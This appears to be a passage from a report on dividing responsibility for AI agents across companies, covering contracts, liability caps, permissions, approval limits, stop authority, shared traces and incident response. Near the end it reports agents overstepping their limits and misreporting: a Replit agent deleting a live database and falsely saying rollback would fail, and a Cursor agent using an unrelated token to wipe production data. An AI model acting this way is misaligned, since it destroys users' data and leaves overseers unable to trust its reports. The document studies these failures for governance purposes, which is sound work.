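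A change that leaves the model running is harder to cover in a contract. OpenAI gives a customer five business days after notice of reduced functionality to decide whether to leave. That is too short for a full retest, and a model that had become less likely to flag new account numbers might not count as having reduced functionality.

The integrator could promise the wholesaler 45 days' notice of any planned change of model, the results of the repeated tests, and the right to stay on the old version until the wholesaler approves the results or the provider withdraws that version. The integrator could keep that promise under Anthropic's current practice. For unannounced changes, it can only promise to run its short weekly tests and report what it finds.

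A customer should check that its supplier allows it to test for unannounced changes. Salesforce forbids customers from accessing its services "for purposes of monitoring their availability, performance or functionality", or for other benchmarking or competitive purposes. The clause is probably aimed at competitors, but its literal wording also rules out a weekly test for such changes. A sentence in the order form permitting safety tests would remove the doubt, since the order form prevails over the main agreement.

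### Audits and news of faults

In its 2025 agreement, OpenAI offered audit reports on its security policies and controls. These can show whether outsiders could break into its systems, but not how often its model checks data from a tool. EU data protection law gives customers a separate right to audit how a supplier handles personal data on their behalf, but that doesn't help them find this out either.

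Anthropic can ask customers for information to check that they follow its usage policy, and customers must tell it promptly if someone compromises their account. But its main terms contain no matching duty to tell customers about a newly discovered weakness in a model. The integrator can at least agree to pass on whatever it learns, and to report within a day any payment to a wrong account, whoever caused the error.

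An audit right is of little use to a wholesaler with no engineers. It would do better to ask for a few specific documents each year, such as the results of the false-account test and a written description of how the data service confirms changes, and for the right to send in an expert if those documents don't arrive.

### Why the standard remedies miss the invoice fraud

A warranty that the software will work as documented would not have helped the wholesaler, because every part did work as documented. A useful warranty would promise an outcome, for example that no money goes to an unconfirmed new account.

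An indemnity is a promise to bear the cost of a claim that somebody else brings. The supplier's demand for its €48,000 is not an intellectual property claim, so none of the suppliers' indemnities in the table would cover it. Even for intellectual property claims, all three limit or exclude cover when the claim arises from combining their product with other companies' products, and an agent is always such a combination.

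The indemnities that customers give are wider. The false account number reached the model in an input, so if the supplier somehow sued the model provider, a provider using Anthropic's terms could argue that the claim related to the integrator's inputs and that the integrator had to pay, with no cap. The argument would fail to the extent that the claim arose from the provider's breach of contract or violation of law.

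The cap is based on the total the integrator paid for all its customers. If one fault in the model hit a hundred wholesalers in the same year, their combined losses would be subject to a cap of one year's fees.

### How a cap removes the reason to check

Suppose the integrator could spend €2,000 a year checking how the data service confirms changes of account and adjusting the agent to match. Without this check, there is a 25% chance each year of losing €48,000, an expected loss of €12,000. The check reduces the chance to 5% and the expected loss to €2,400. This is a reduction of €9,600, or a net gain of €7,600 after the cost of the check.

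Now suppose the contract makes the integrator liable for the loss but caps its liability at €5,000. Doing the check would cost the integrator €2,000 and cut its expected bill by only €1,000, from €1,250 to €250. The wholesaler would save another €8,600. The integrator therefore has no financial reason to do the check, although it would leave the two companies €7,600 better off overall.

| Integrator's liability | Expected saving from the check | After paying €2,000 |
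|---|---|---|
| The whole loss | €9,600 | €7,600 gain |
| Up to €5,000 | €1,000 | €1,000 loss |
| Up to €10,000 | €2,000 | Nothing either way |
| Up to €15,000 | €3,000 | €1,000 gain |
| The whole loss, but the wholesaler can prove its claim only one time in five | €1,920 | €80 loss |

The break-even cap is the cost of the precaution divided by the reduction in risk, here €2,000 ÷ 0.20, or €10,000. A separate cap of €15,000 for payments to wrong accounts would therefore be enough for the wholesaler, without unlimited liability, and the €5,000 cap could stay in place for everything else.

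The last row shows that the wording of the duty matters as much as the cap. If the integrator has promised only "reasonable care" and holds the logs, the wholesaler may rarely be able to prove a breach. A breach is easy to prove if the contract requires the integrator to carry out the check by a fixed date and hand over a report, or to keep the agent's records and share them after a loss.

The wholesaler could also pay for the check and still gain €6,600 a year. It should pay only when it receives the report, because an integrator that has already been paid would still save €1,000 by skipping the check, which costs it €2,000 and lowers its expected liability by €1,000.

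These figures are invented, and few companies know their risks this precisely. The calculation also leaves out damage to reputation. If a fraud would cost the integrator another €5,000 or more in lost business, it would have reason to do the check even with the low cap. That may well be true of a small integrator with a few large customers, but it is less likely for a model provider with many thousands of customers.

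Some cap on the integrator's liability is reasonable. An integrator that charges €6,000 a year can't sensibly accept unlimited liability for payments of any size, and it may not have the money to pay a large claim. A wholesaler that could recover every loss would also have less reason to watch its own bank account. A €15,000 cap gives it plenty of reason to be careful, because it would still bear €33,000 of the loss.

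### Bargaining with a much larger company

Simple bargaining theory suggests that bargaining power, the common explanation, is only part of the reason small customers usually get the standard terms. Suppose a longer notice period is worth €5,000 a year to the integrator and would cost the model provider €3,000. Any surcharge between those amounts leaves both better off, so even a powerful provider would agree to the clause, though it would charge nearly €5,000.

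However, negotiation also costs money. If a special contract for one small customer would take €4,000 of the provider's legal and engineering time, that would exceed the €2,000 gain, and the parties would leave the clause out. A bank to which the same clause is worth €500,000 will probably get it. The integrator also has to know what the clause is worth, which is difficult if the provider hasn't disclosed its model's weaknesses.

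*Fine-Tuning Games* (2023), by Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, models a related bargain. A "generalist" builds a general-purpose technology, and a "specialist" adapts it for one field. They first agree how to share the revenue. The generalist then decides how much to invest in the technology, and the specialist decides how much to add. Each wants the other to invest, because they share the revenue but bear their own costs. For a broad class of costs and revenues, there are agreements under which both contribute and neither could gain without the other losing. A generalist that took almost all the revenue could end up worse off, since the specialist would have little reason to improve the product.

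This gives a large model provider some reason to leave integrators a decent margin. It gives less reason to accept liability, because the mathematical model covers performance and revenue, and an integrator can remain profitable while its customers bear the losses. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a later paper by the same researchers, adds safety to the game. It finds that a weak safety requirement on the specialist alone can make the finished product less safe, because the generalist can invest less and leave the specialist to make up the difference. A contract that passes every duty down to the integrator could plausibly have the same effect. Both papers use mathematical models, and neither measures how real companies negotiate.

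Threatening to switch suppliers gives a small integrator limited leverage, because the main alternatives also cap liability at a year's fees. But according to ConductAtlas, Google Cloud's cap is the greater of 12 months' fees and $25,000. An integrator that spends €3,000 a year would therefore have a much higher cap with Google, although it would still have to show that Google had broken a promise.

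UK law also generally requires a company that limits its liability in its standard terms to show that the limit is reasonable, even when the customer is another business. A British integrator couldn't rely on this rule against Anthropic, whose terms put UK customers under Irish law and send disputes to arbitration in Dublin. The wholesaler would have a better chance of challenging a British integrator's limit if English law governed their contract.

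### Companies that never signed

A contract generally binds only those who agree to it. The wholesaler and the integrator can agree that somebody must report every changed account number, but this doesn't oblige the data service to do so. If the integrator reads the directory through an ordinary subscription, the data service owes it what the subscription terms provide. The wholesaler and the integrator also can't agree between themselves to make the supplier bear the loss, because the wholesaler still owes the supplier the money.

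The usual solution is a series of matching contracts. The wholesaler asks the integrator for a day's notice of changed account numbers, and the integrator gets the same promise from the data service. If the data service breaks its promise, the wholesaler claims from the integrator, which claims from the data service. Each claim is subject to a different liability cap, and the bankruptcy of a company in the middle can prevent the loss from being passed back to the company that caused it.

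Since 1999, English law has allowed a third party to directly enforce a contract term that the contracting parties intended to benefit it. The data service's contract could therefore name the integrator's customers as beneficiaries. Standard terms often rule this out, as Salesforce's do.

Platforms that connect agents to tools can leave a similar gap. Makers of apps that connect ChatGPT to other tools accept OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025). Customers accept OpenAI's service terms, under which they use other companies' apps at their own risk. They also accept the app maker's terms, but they are not party to the contract between the app maker and OpenAI.

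### Ready-made clauses, and whether contracts are enough

Model clauses reduce the cost of negotiating. In 2025 a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission published updated clauses for public purchases of AI systems, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. They are based on clauses drafted by the city of Amsterdam and cover topics including risk management, documentation and human oversight. A private wholesaler could use the lighter version as a checklist.

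A buyer using the clauses would still have to negotiate liability and payment, the terms that mattered most in the invoice case, because the clauses leave them to the main contract. An expert group has drafted non-binding clauses for the European Commission, under the EU's Data Act, that do cover liability and changes to terms, but they are for cloud services. Suppliers don't have to accept either set. A public body can make its clauses a condition of bidding, but a small wholesaler that sends them to a large model provider will probably get no reply.

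The argument for leaving all of this to negotiated contracts is strong when the chain is short and fixed and only the companies in it can lose money. Companies know their own businesses better than a legislator does, and can assign each precaution to whoever can take it most cheaply. The wholesaler and the integrator could agree to a higher cap, a yearly report and a rule about changed accounts, which would fix most of what went wrong without any new law.

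It becomes weaker when nobody has identified the risk, because the parties can't put a price on it, and weaker still when other people bear the losses. The self-employed drivers who were offered fewer routes after the agents began sharing payment notes were not parties to the contract between the wholesaler and the integrator. If sharing the notes saved the wholesaler money, both companies could gain from a contract that allowed it.

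## Dividing permissions, approvals and monitoring while the agent runs

A contract can settle who pays for a wrong transfer, but preventing one depends on controls that several companies share while the agent runs. The model provider shapes how its model behaves and sets the rules for using it. The integrator chooses the agent's tools and builds its limits. The deployer grants access to its own accounts and data, and its staff approve some of the actions.

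Most controls need work from more than one company. For example, the wholesaler picks the approval limit, but the integrator's software enforces it. If both companies are responsible for a control, each may assume that the other has checked it. The table therefore gives every control on the invoice agent one accountable owner, who must make sure it works even when others carry it out. Another business could reasonably choose different owners.

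| Control | Accountable owner | What others must do |
|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour and usage rules | Model provider's product manager | The integrator reports odd behaviour |
| Model version, tools and built-in checks | Integrator's lead engineer | The wholesaler approves the test results |
| Checks on changes to directory entries | Data service's operations manager | Suppliers protect their logins |
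| The agent's access to the bank | Wholesaler's finance director | The bank issues a separate login |
| Spending limits | Wholesaler's finance director | The integrator builds them |
| Approval of individual payments | Wholesaler's accounts manager | The integrator shows the account's history on the approval screen |
| Watching payments as they happen | Wholesaler's accounts manager | The integrator sends alerts |
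| A trace that covers the whole workflow | Integrator's lead engineer | Every company records the agreed identifiers |

The rows for the model provider and the data service are the weakest, because the wholesaler can't appoint anyone at either company. The wholesaler needs its own backup control for each, such as the rule that puts a hold on payments to recently changed accounts.

### Least privilege and separate identities

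Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires, for only as long as it needs it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, illustrates the danger of broader access with a hypothetical procurement agent. A company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the workflow and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the agent's trusted identity. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few rights gets a more powerful program to act for them.

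The invoice fraud worked in a similar way, through an altered directory entry instead of a hijacked tool.

The six agencies recommend credentials that expire when a job is finished, and would bar agents from changing their own privileges. They also want software to check permission at every request, because a system that checks only at start-up may go on using an out-of-date "allow". These precautions are sensible, but none of them would have stopped the six payments, because the agent had permission to pay invoices. A narrower permission, which let the agent's bank login pay only accounts that a clerk had already confirmed, would have prevented the first €8,000 from leaving.

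The agent also needs its own login. If it uses the finance director's, the bank can't tell the agent from the director, and cancelling the login locks out the director as well. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys and keeping a registry of approved agents, so that other systems can reject any unlisted agent.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) suggests tying each agent's identity to a supervising agent, a person or a department. The company should record whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular person. Nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have. For example, a clerk who may approve payments up to €2,000 couldn't authorise the agent to spend €10,000.

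Singapore's framework acknowledges that current identity systems don't handle agents well. They usually fix permissions in advance and assume one person per login, whereas an agent may act for several people with different rights and start sub-agents. The invoice agent avoids the most serious of these problems because it works for one department and isn't allowed to delegate.

### Limits that add up across payments

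The wholesaler's €10,000 limit applied to each payment separately. Singapore's framework describes a similar rule, giving payments above a predefined amount as an example of a step that needs human approval. A weekly limit on the total paid to each account would have worked better. If a person had to approve any payment that took that total above €10,000, the first €8,000 would go through, but the software would hold the second payment, which would bring the total to €16,000, and the four after it.

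A fraudster could avoid this by changing six suppliers' entries and using a different account for each. The table compares several limits, assuming that all six payments fall in the same week and that a clerk who looks into a held payment finds the fraud.

| Rule | Loss with one false account | Loss with six false accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Approval above €10,000 per payment | €48,000 | €48,000 |
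| Approval above €10,000 a week per account | €8,000 | €48,000 |
| Approval above €10,000 a week for all recently changed accounts together | €8,000 | €8,000 |
| Approval above €100,000 a day for the whole agent | €48,000 | €48,000 |
| No payment to a changed account until a clerk confirms it | Nothing | Nothing |

The last rule is the best, but it depends on the clerk making the call properly, so a limit on the total is a useful second defence. The limit for the whole agent does little here because it has to be higher than an ordinary day's payments. A weekly limit also doesn't stop a fraudster who takes one payment a week.

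These totals work only if the software counts correctly. If six requests arrive at once and the software checks each one before recording the others, it compares all six with a total of zero and lets them through. The software should therefore reserve the amount before it sends the payment. It also needs one counter for all the agents that share a budget, since three sub-agents with separate €10,000 limits could spend €30,000 between them.

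### When approval becomes a formality

Singapore's framework describes four levels of human involvement. A person may direct every step, work alongside the agent, approve only critical steps, or just observe. The invoice agent needed approval for amounts above €10,000, and below that the wholesaler's staff could only observe.

The framework recommends human approval when an agent does something unusual and before high-stakes or irreversible actions, including payments. Taken literally, this recommendation would require a person to approve every invoice, which would remove much of the reason for having the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On that advice, the wholesaler probably shouldn't let an agent pay invoices at all. But their guidance also recommends human approval for high-impact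 actions, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to go beyond low-risk tasks.

A person who had to approve everything the agent does would not have time to check it properly. Suppose the agent prepares 240 payments a day and a clerk has two hours to approve them, or 30 seconds each. Calling a supplier to confirm an account number takes five minutes, so the clerk could confirm only 24 and at most glance at the other 216. If the software sends the clerk only the payments for which the supplier's account number has changed, say 1% of the total, the calls take about 12 minutes a day.

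The clerk also needs the right information. In the invoice case, a screen showing the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount would have been correct, but the clerk could not have noticed anything wrong from it. A useful screen would show the old and new account numbers, the date of the change, and how the supplier confirmed it.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, in its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, recommends concise approval requests that give the key risk factors and a confidence score. The risk factors would help, but the score could do harm. The integrator had told the agent to treat the directory as authoritative, so the agent might well have reported high confidence in the false account number. Jenkins and colleagues warn that an agent may present a confident narrative that encourages automation bias, the tendency to trust an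 automated system too much. It is safer for ordinary software to produce the risk factors by comparing each account number with those the wholesaler has paid before.

Automation bias tends to get worse when a system has been reliable for a long time. Singapore's framework recommends training approvers to recognise common failures and regularly auditing whether their oversight still works. The wholesaler could audit its clerks by occasionally sending them test requests with false account numbers and no real payment behind them, and counting how many they reject. If they approve nine out of ten, the control isn't working, even if the log contains an approval for every payment.

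Adding an agent as an approver is cheaper than adding a person. The six agencies suggest having several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and adding a person for high-stakes ones. A second agent would help stop the invoice fraud only if it checked account numbers against a source other than the directory, such as the wholesaler's own payment history.

### Who can stop the agent

Stop authority is the right and the technical ability to halt an agent. A person who has only one of these can't be relied on to stop it. The model provider, the integrator and the deployer of the invoice agent should each have someone with both.

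| Layer | Who holds stop authority | How they use it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model provider's duty manager | Suspends the integrator's access | Stops the agents of all the integrator's customers |
| Agent | Integrator's engineer on call | Turns off the payment tool | May not know which payments are wrong |
| Directory | Data service's operations manager | Locks the supplier's entry | An agent that has already read the entry may still pay |
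| Business process | Wholesaler's accounts manager | Cancels the agent's bank login | Genuine invoices go unpaid for a while |
| Bank | Bank's fraud team | Blocks outgoing payments | May also block payments that staff make by hand |

The accounts manager should usually act first, because the wholesaler can see the money leaving and a short pause does it little harm. Cancelling the bank login also works without the integrator's help. If the only stop button were on the integrator's website, an outage could leave the wholesaler unable to stop the agent from making payments.

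Stopping the agent should be easier than restarting it. The wholesaler might let any accounts clerk pause payments but let only the finance director resume them. Before the agent restarts, somebody has to compare its records with the bank statement. An agent that stopped after sending a payment but before recording it might otherwise pay the same invoice twice.

A person would probably have been too slow to prevent the original loss, because an agent can send six payments in seconds. The six agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and defaults that make it stop and ask a person when it is uncertain. They also recommend designing agents so that some functions keep working when others fail. The invoice agent could still read invoices and prepare payments while its permission to send them is off. Partial operation matters more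 in places like the hospital, where switching off the system that monitors ward patients would be dangerous unless nurses could take over at once.

### Traces that several companies can join

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assesses agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to learn who uses agents, where, why and how. It also considers how these would work with different companies in the supply chain, including providers of hardware and software services. Later guidance recommends all three, but combining different companies' records is still hard.

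Singapore's framework suggests real-time alerts for attempts at unauthorised access and for repeated failed tool calls. The six payments would have triggered neither, because every call was authorised and succeeded. An alert for several payments in one morning to an account the wholesaler had never used would have been more useful. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several independent monitors that compare an agent's reports with system logs, and advise against giving agents write access to those logs.

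A trace is a time-ordered record of an agent's inputs, decisions, tool calls and actions. The next table uses invented details to show how the companies' records of the first payment might fit together.

| Time (UTC) | Who records it | Event | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 16:40:10 | Data service | The supplier's account number changes, creating version 12 of its entry | Change 5521 |
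| 3 March, 09:00:04 | Integrator | The directory returns version 12 to the agent | Run 702, lookup 8831 |
| 3 March, 09:00:06 | Model provider | Model version 4.1 requests a payment of €8,000 | Run 702, request 19 |
| 3 March, 09:00:07 | Integrator | The wrapper allows the payment without approval, under rule 3, which the finance director set in January | Run 702 |
| 3 March, 09:00:09 | Bank | The agent's login sends €8,000 | Run 702, payment 4407 |

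The shared run number connects the last four records. The data service has no record of the run, so the integrator has to store the lookup number and the entry's version to trace the run back to the change. If the model provider or the bank couldn't store the run number, the integrator could store their reference numbers instead.

The companies also need synchronised clocks. Suppose the data service recorded a change to an account number at 10:02, and the agent looked the number up at 10:05. If the integrator's clock was five minutes slow, the integrator would have recorded the lookup at 10:00, and the agent would seem to have read the true number before it was changed.

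Version numbers let an engineer repeat the run with the same model, instructions and rules. The trace should also contain the account number that the directory returned, because the directory may be corrected before anyone reviews the run.

The authority for each action is easy to leave out of a trace. Without the reference to rule 3, the trace would show that nobody approved the payment, but not whether it needed approval. The six agencies recommend recording the whole chain of permissions when one agent delegates to another. The invoice agent's chain is short, since the finance director set a rule and the wrapper applied it.

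These fields take up little space. Full logs are much larger, and the agencies note that long chains of reasoning can fill them with repetitive or irrelevant material. They add that an agent's tools may act outside the area its operator monitors, so even a detailed log from the integrator wouldn't replace the data service's record of the change.

### The 2026 proposal for explicit provenance

Hu and colleagues propose "explicit provenance", under which records should make it possible to reconstruct events, measure each component's contribution to a harm, trace it to a company, and intervene before the harm is irreversible. They would start with a list linking every component to the company that developed, deployed or maintains it. Before the agent goes live, each company would also document its obligations and the points at which it would intervene. The responsibility table above is a simple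 version of this.

They define a company's causal contribution as the probability of the harm in the actual run minus the probability of the harm in the same run without that company's relevant decisions. In the invoice case, the loss was practically certain once the agent had read the false entry. It wouldn't have happened if the data service had refused the change, so the data service's contribution is 1 − 0 = 1. It also wouldn't have happened if the integrator's software had held payments to changed accounts, so the integrator's contribution is also 1.

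Hu and colleagues then turn these contributions into shares of responsibility, counting only companies that could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Any remainder goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for instance through standards or certification. If both companies could have foreseen the fraud, they get equal shares, even if one could have prevented it for €10 and the other only for €10,000.

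The formula works less well when either of two faults alone would have caused the harm. Suppose two directories both gave the agent the false number, and it would have paid after reading either one. Correcting only one directory would not have stopped the payment, so each would have a contribution of zero. Hu and colleagues describe the measure as a theoretical anchor that investigators can only approximate, for example by replaying a run with one part changed. Such a replay is difficult when the parts belong to different companies.

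In their experiments, they trained monitors to predict from the first part of a run whether an agent would fail, using four sets of test tasks. All the monitors did much better than random guessing. In the web-browsing tasks, one monitor estimated a 51% risk of failure when the agent entered a badly chosen search query, typically about a quarter of the way through the run. A company that stopped every such run would interrupt almost as many successes as failures. Alerting a person might be better, if someone had time to check the run.

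The monitors learned from runs in which the agent failed its task. The invoice agent completed its task six times and its steps would have looked normal, so a similar monitor would probably have missed the fraud. Hu and colleagues also hold the developer of the agent's tool responsible for the badly chosen query, because the developer did not specify the limits of the search. That conclusion is the researchers' own, since the monitor recorded only what the agent had typed.

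Hu and colleagues consider the objection that such detailed records would be expensive and favour large companies. They reply, citing research on self-driving cars, that lack of trust holds back the use of agents more than lack of technical ability does. This may be true of the market as a whole, but it doesn't help a small integrator pay for the records. Such an integrator could much more easily afford the few fields in the joined trace.

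### Privacy, confidentiality and deletion

A full trace of the invoice agent would contain suppliers' bank details, the integrator's confidential instructions, and perhaps how many seconds each clerk spent on every approval. Collecting more of this data makes a company more attractive to attackers. Jenkins and colleagues suggest layered records, with role-based access and different retention periods for routine data and evidence. They would judge such a system by whether regulators, courts and affected people can answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information.

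The integrator could keep two layers of records. The first would hold identifiers, times, versions, amounts and rules, and the integrator would keep it long enough to cover late complaints. The second would hold the full text of requests and tool results. Only a few people could open it, and the integrator would delete it sooner.

The first layer could store a code computed from each account number instead of the number itself, and the companies could compare codes to see whether they used the same account. They would need to compute the codes with a secret key, because somebody who obtained a log of ordinary hashes could hash every possible account number at a bank and look for a match.

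Short retention periods can still leave a gap in the trace. If the supplier complains on 17 April about the payment of 3 March, a model provider that deletes requests after 30 days would already have erased its record on 2 April. A stored hash could prove that somebody else's copy was unaltered, but it couldn't restore the deleted text. The integrator therefore has to keep its own copy of what it sent and received, if its contracts allow this.

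The law doesn't set one log retention period for all companies. The AI Act's six-month minimum doesn't apply here, because the invoice agent isn't high-risk. Where suppliers are sole traders, EU data protection law bars the wholesaler from keeping their personal data longer than it needs to. The wholesaler could check how late suppliers have complained in the past and keep logs long enough to cover nearly all of those cases.

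### What official guidance assigns to whom

The guidance from the six agencies and from Singapore recommends similar controls but divides the work differently.

| Matter | Six agencies | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the division | Stages in the agent's life | The deploying organisation and its relations with others |
| Design and development | Mainly developers, with vendors joining in at the development stage | Product teams, if the organisation builds its own agent |
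| Deployment and operation | Vendors and operators | The deploying organisation, which divides tasks among leaders, product teams, security teams and users |
| Outside components | Check the source, keep a registry and allow only approved tools | Settle obligations by contract and check that the product offers enough control |
| Human approval | Designers or operators decide when it is necessary | The deploying organisation sets checkpoints and audits them |

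The six agencies address one long list of operating controls to both vendors and operators. For the invoice agent, those are the integrator and the wholesaler, so the list doesn't establish which of them should monitor the payments. The agencies do tell organisations to assign responsibility clearly, and a table like the one at the start of this section is one way to do that.

Singapore's framework is clearer that the organisation deploying the agent and the people overseeing it remain accountable. It also advises that if a supplier's product lacks features such as separate identity tokens for each agent or logs of tool calls, deployers should consider choosing another product, building their own, or limiting what they use the agent for. This is good advice for a bank with an engineering department, but a small wholesaler may only be able to choose another product or limit the agent's use.

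Both documents are guidance, and Singapore is still revising its approach. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports that version 1.5, published in May, drew on feedback from more than 60 companies and expanded the guidance on multi-agent risks and human accountability. Senior minister of state Jasmin Lau told Parliament in November that the government was working with industry, regulators and international partners on safeguards and standards for agents, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

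The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has not got as far. It began its work on agent standards on 17 February, according to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). A related project on agents' identities and permissions took comments until 2 April. The law firm Pillsbury says this project may lead to a demonstration of how existing identity standards can work for agents. NIST's initiatives don't bind companies, but NIST frameworks often influence regulators and buyers, according to Pillsbury.

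NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. As of 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* listed single-agent and multi-agent systems only as proposed use cases. The one outline available for download covered predictive AI. (An executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so anyone looking for this work may need the new name.)

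Good figures on how many deployers have these controls are hard to find. Hu and colleagues cite two surveys of adoption but don't give the sample sizes. McKinsey found that 23% of respondents were scaling up agentic systems and another 39% were experimenting, while 79% of senior executives told PwC that their companies were already adopting agents. The gap between 23% and 79% suggests that the answer depends heavily on the question and on who is asked. Hu and colleagues also cite Deloitte's conclusion that companies are expanding their use of agents faster than their safeguards. This may well be right, but all three firms sell advice on AI, and none of the figures shows how many companies limit an agent's total spending, test their approvers or can stop an agent without calling its supplier.

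## Responding to an incident that crosses company boundaries

When the supplier asks the wholesaler why its six invoices are unpaid, the wholesaler has to act within hours but can do only part of the work itself. The table lists the steps in order.

| Step | Who can do it for the invoice agent | Where delay arises |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | The wholesaler, by cancelling the agent's bank login | The clerk who takes the call has no authority to stop it |
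| Revoke other access | The data service and anyone else who issued a login | Nobody has a full list of the agent's logins |
| Preserve records | Each company, for its own records | Automatic deletion continues until somebody halts it |
| Warn others | The wholesaler warns its bank, the integrator and the data service; the data service warns its other customers | Companies wait until they are sure of the cause |
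| Reconstruct events | The integrator, with extracts from the others | Confidentiality; records that share no identifiers |
| Repair | The data service changes how it confirms new accounts; the integrator adds a hold on changed accounts | Each company thinks the other's repair is enough |
| Report | Depends on the law and the contracts | Nobody has checked which duties apply |

In practice the first four steps overlap. The wholesaler should call its bank at once, because the bank may still be able to recall the money. It should also disable the agent's logins rather than delete them, since deleting an account can also erase its history. Repairs can also destroy evidence. If the data service corrects the supplier's entry without keeping a copy, the false account number remains only in other companies' records.

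An early warning doesn't have to explain the cause. The wholesaler can send the time of the first payment, the false account number, the agent's run number and a note of what it has already stopped. The data service can then search for other entries with the same account number, which nobody else in the chain can do.

### Stolen access to a chat agent

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its supplier, Salesloft, let these companies connect it to other services, such as the Salesforce accounts where they keep customer records. Each connection gave Drift a token, a digital key that lets one program into another without a password. In August 2025 an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from companies' Salesforce accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The attacker needed only the access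 that companies had given Drift, and the chat agent itself did not misbehave.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet security company and one of those users, published a detailed timeline. The table combines that timeline with Google's advisory, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days after the theft from Cloudflare |
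|---|---|---|
| 17 August | The attacker copies the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes | 0 |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens for all customers | 3 |
| 23 August | They notify Cloudflare | 6 |
| 25 August | Cloudflare begins its own full investigation | 8 |
| 28 August | Google warns that the theft also affects Drift's connections to other services | 11 |
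| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its affected customers | 16 |

Cloudflare could have disconnected Drift at any time but had no reason to until someone told it about the breach. Its customers, in turn, relied on Cloudflare to tell them. Some had pasted passwords or keys into support requests, and only they could replace those that gave access to their own systems. Cloudflare found 104 of its own keys in the stolen text and replaced them without waiting for customers to act.

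Once Salesloft began revoking tokens centrally, the process was quick, but it did not cover every connection. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, customers that had connected Drift to another service with a key they managed themselves had to revoke that key at the other service. The advice also changed, and a customer that read only the first notice might have done nothing. On 26 August Google passed on Salesloft's view that customers without a Salesforce connection were unaffected. Two days later, Google told every Drift customer to treat all connected tokens as potentially compromised.

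The attacker tried to hide the theft by deleting the record of the export, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from other logs. Cloudflare warns that security teams need logs of traffic between two outside suppliers, but that these can be difficult to capture.

Cloudflare and Google don't say in their accounts of the incident who first noticed the theft. Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that Salesloft hired, dated the start of the intrusion to 22 March, about five months before anyone revoked the tokens. The attacker had got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, and later into Drift's cloud systems. In September CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account. Salesloft's summary of the finished investigation mentions access tokens for that account, but not how the attacker obtained them.

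### A false answer about recovery

Replit runs a platform where people build software by instructing an AI agent. In July 2025, its agent deleted the live database of an app that the investor Jason Lemkin was building. Replit supplied the agent, the database and the hosting. Lemkin was the deployer, and he was the one who noticed the loss.

According to Fortune (2025), the agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, would not work. It did work, as Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. Fortune credits Lemkin with recovering the data, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options, and these accounts don't establish which. In either case, a company that has lost data should check with the supplier's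 documentation or staff before accepting an agent's claim that recovery is impossible.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly within two days. He said Replit had started to separate test databases from live ones, and he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, NDTV reported. Replit could do this without negotiating with anyone because it controlled both the agent and the database.

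### Nine seconds and thirty hours

PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, used Cursor's coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and hosted its data with Railway. On 24 April 2026, the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a login problem. It found a Railway access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database in nine seconds. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says he contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

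Nobody at PocketOS could have pressed a stop button in time. Only Railway could have delayed the deletion or found out whether the data still existed. More than 30 hours later, it had not given Crane an answer. He restored a three-month-old backup and spent the Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails as their customers arrived to collect cars.

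Railway later recovered all the data. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable to the customer, and that Railway also keeps separate offsite copies for disasters. Much of the harm to the rental firms therefore came from the delay in establishing that the data had survived.

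The two accounts differ about the token. PocketOS had created it to manage web addresses, but it could also delete databases. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit a token's powers. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway's process didn't make the choice obvious. Each company has an interest in its own version. In both accounts, the token had far more power than its task required. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions made by software, matching the delay it already had for people using its website.

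Railway had some warning. In a support thread titled *Postgress volume lost*, another customer asked for help after losing data on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that the software command deleted data immediately and permanently. Either that customer's data was also recoverable and the employee didn't know, or Railway could recover PocketOS's data by means it could not use for every customer. A single support request can look like a customer's mistake, and this one evidently did not lead Railway to change the command before PocketOS lost its database.

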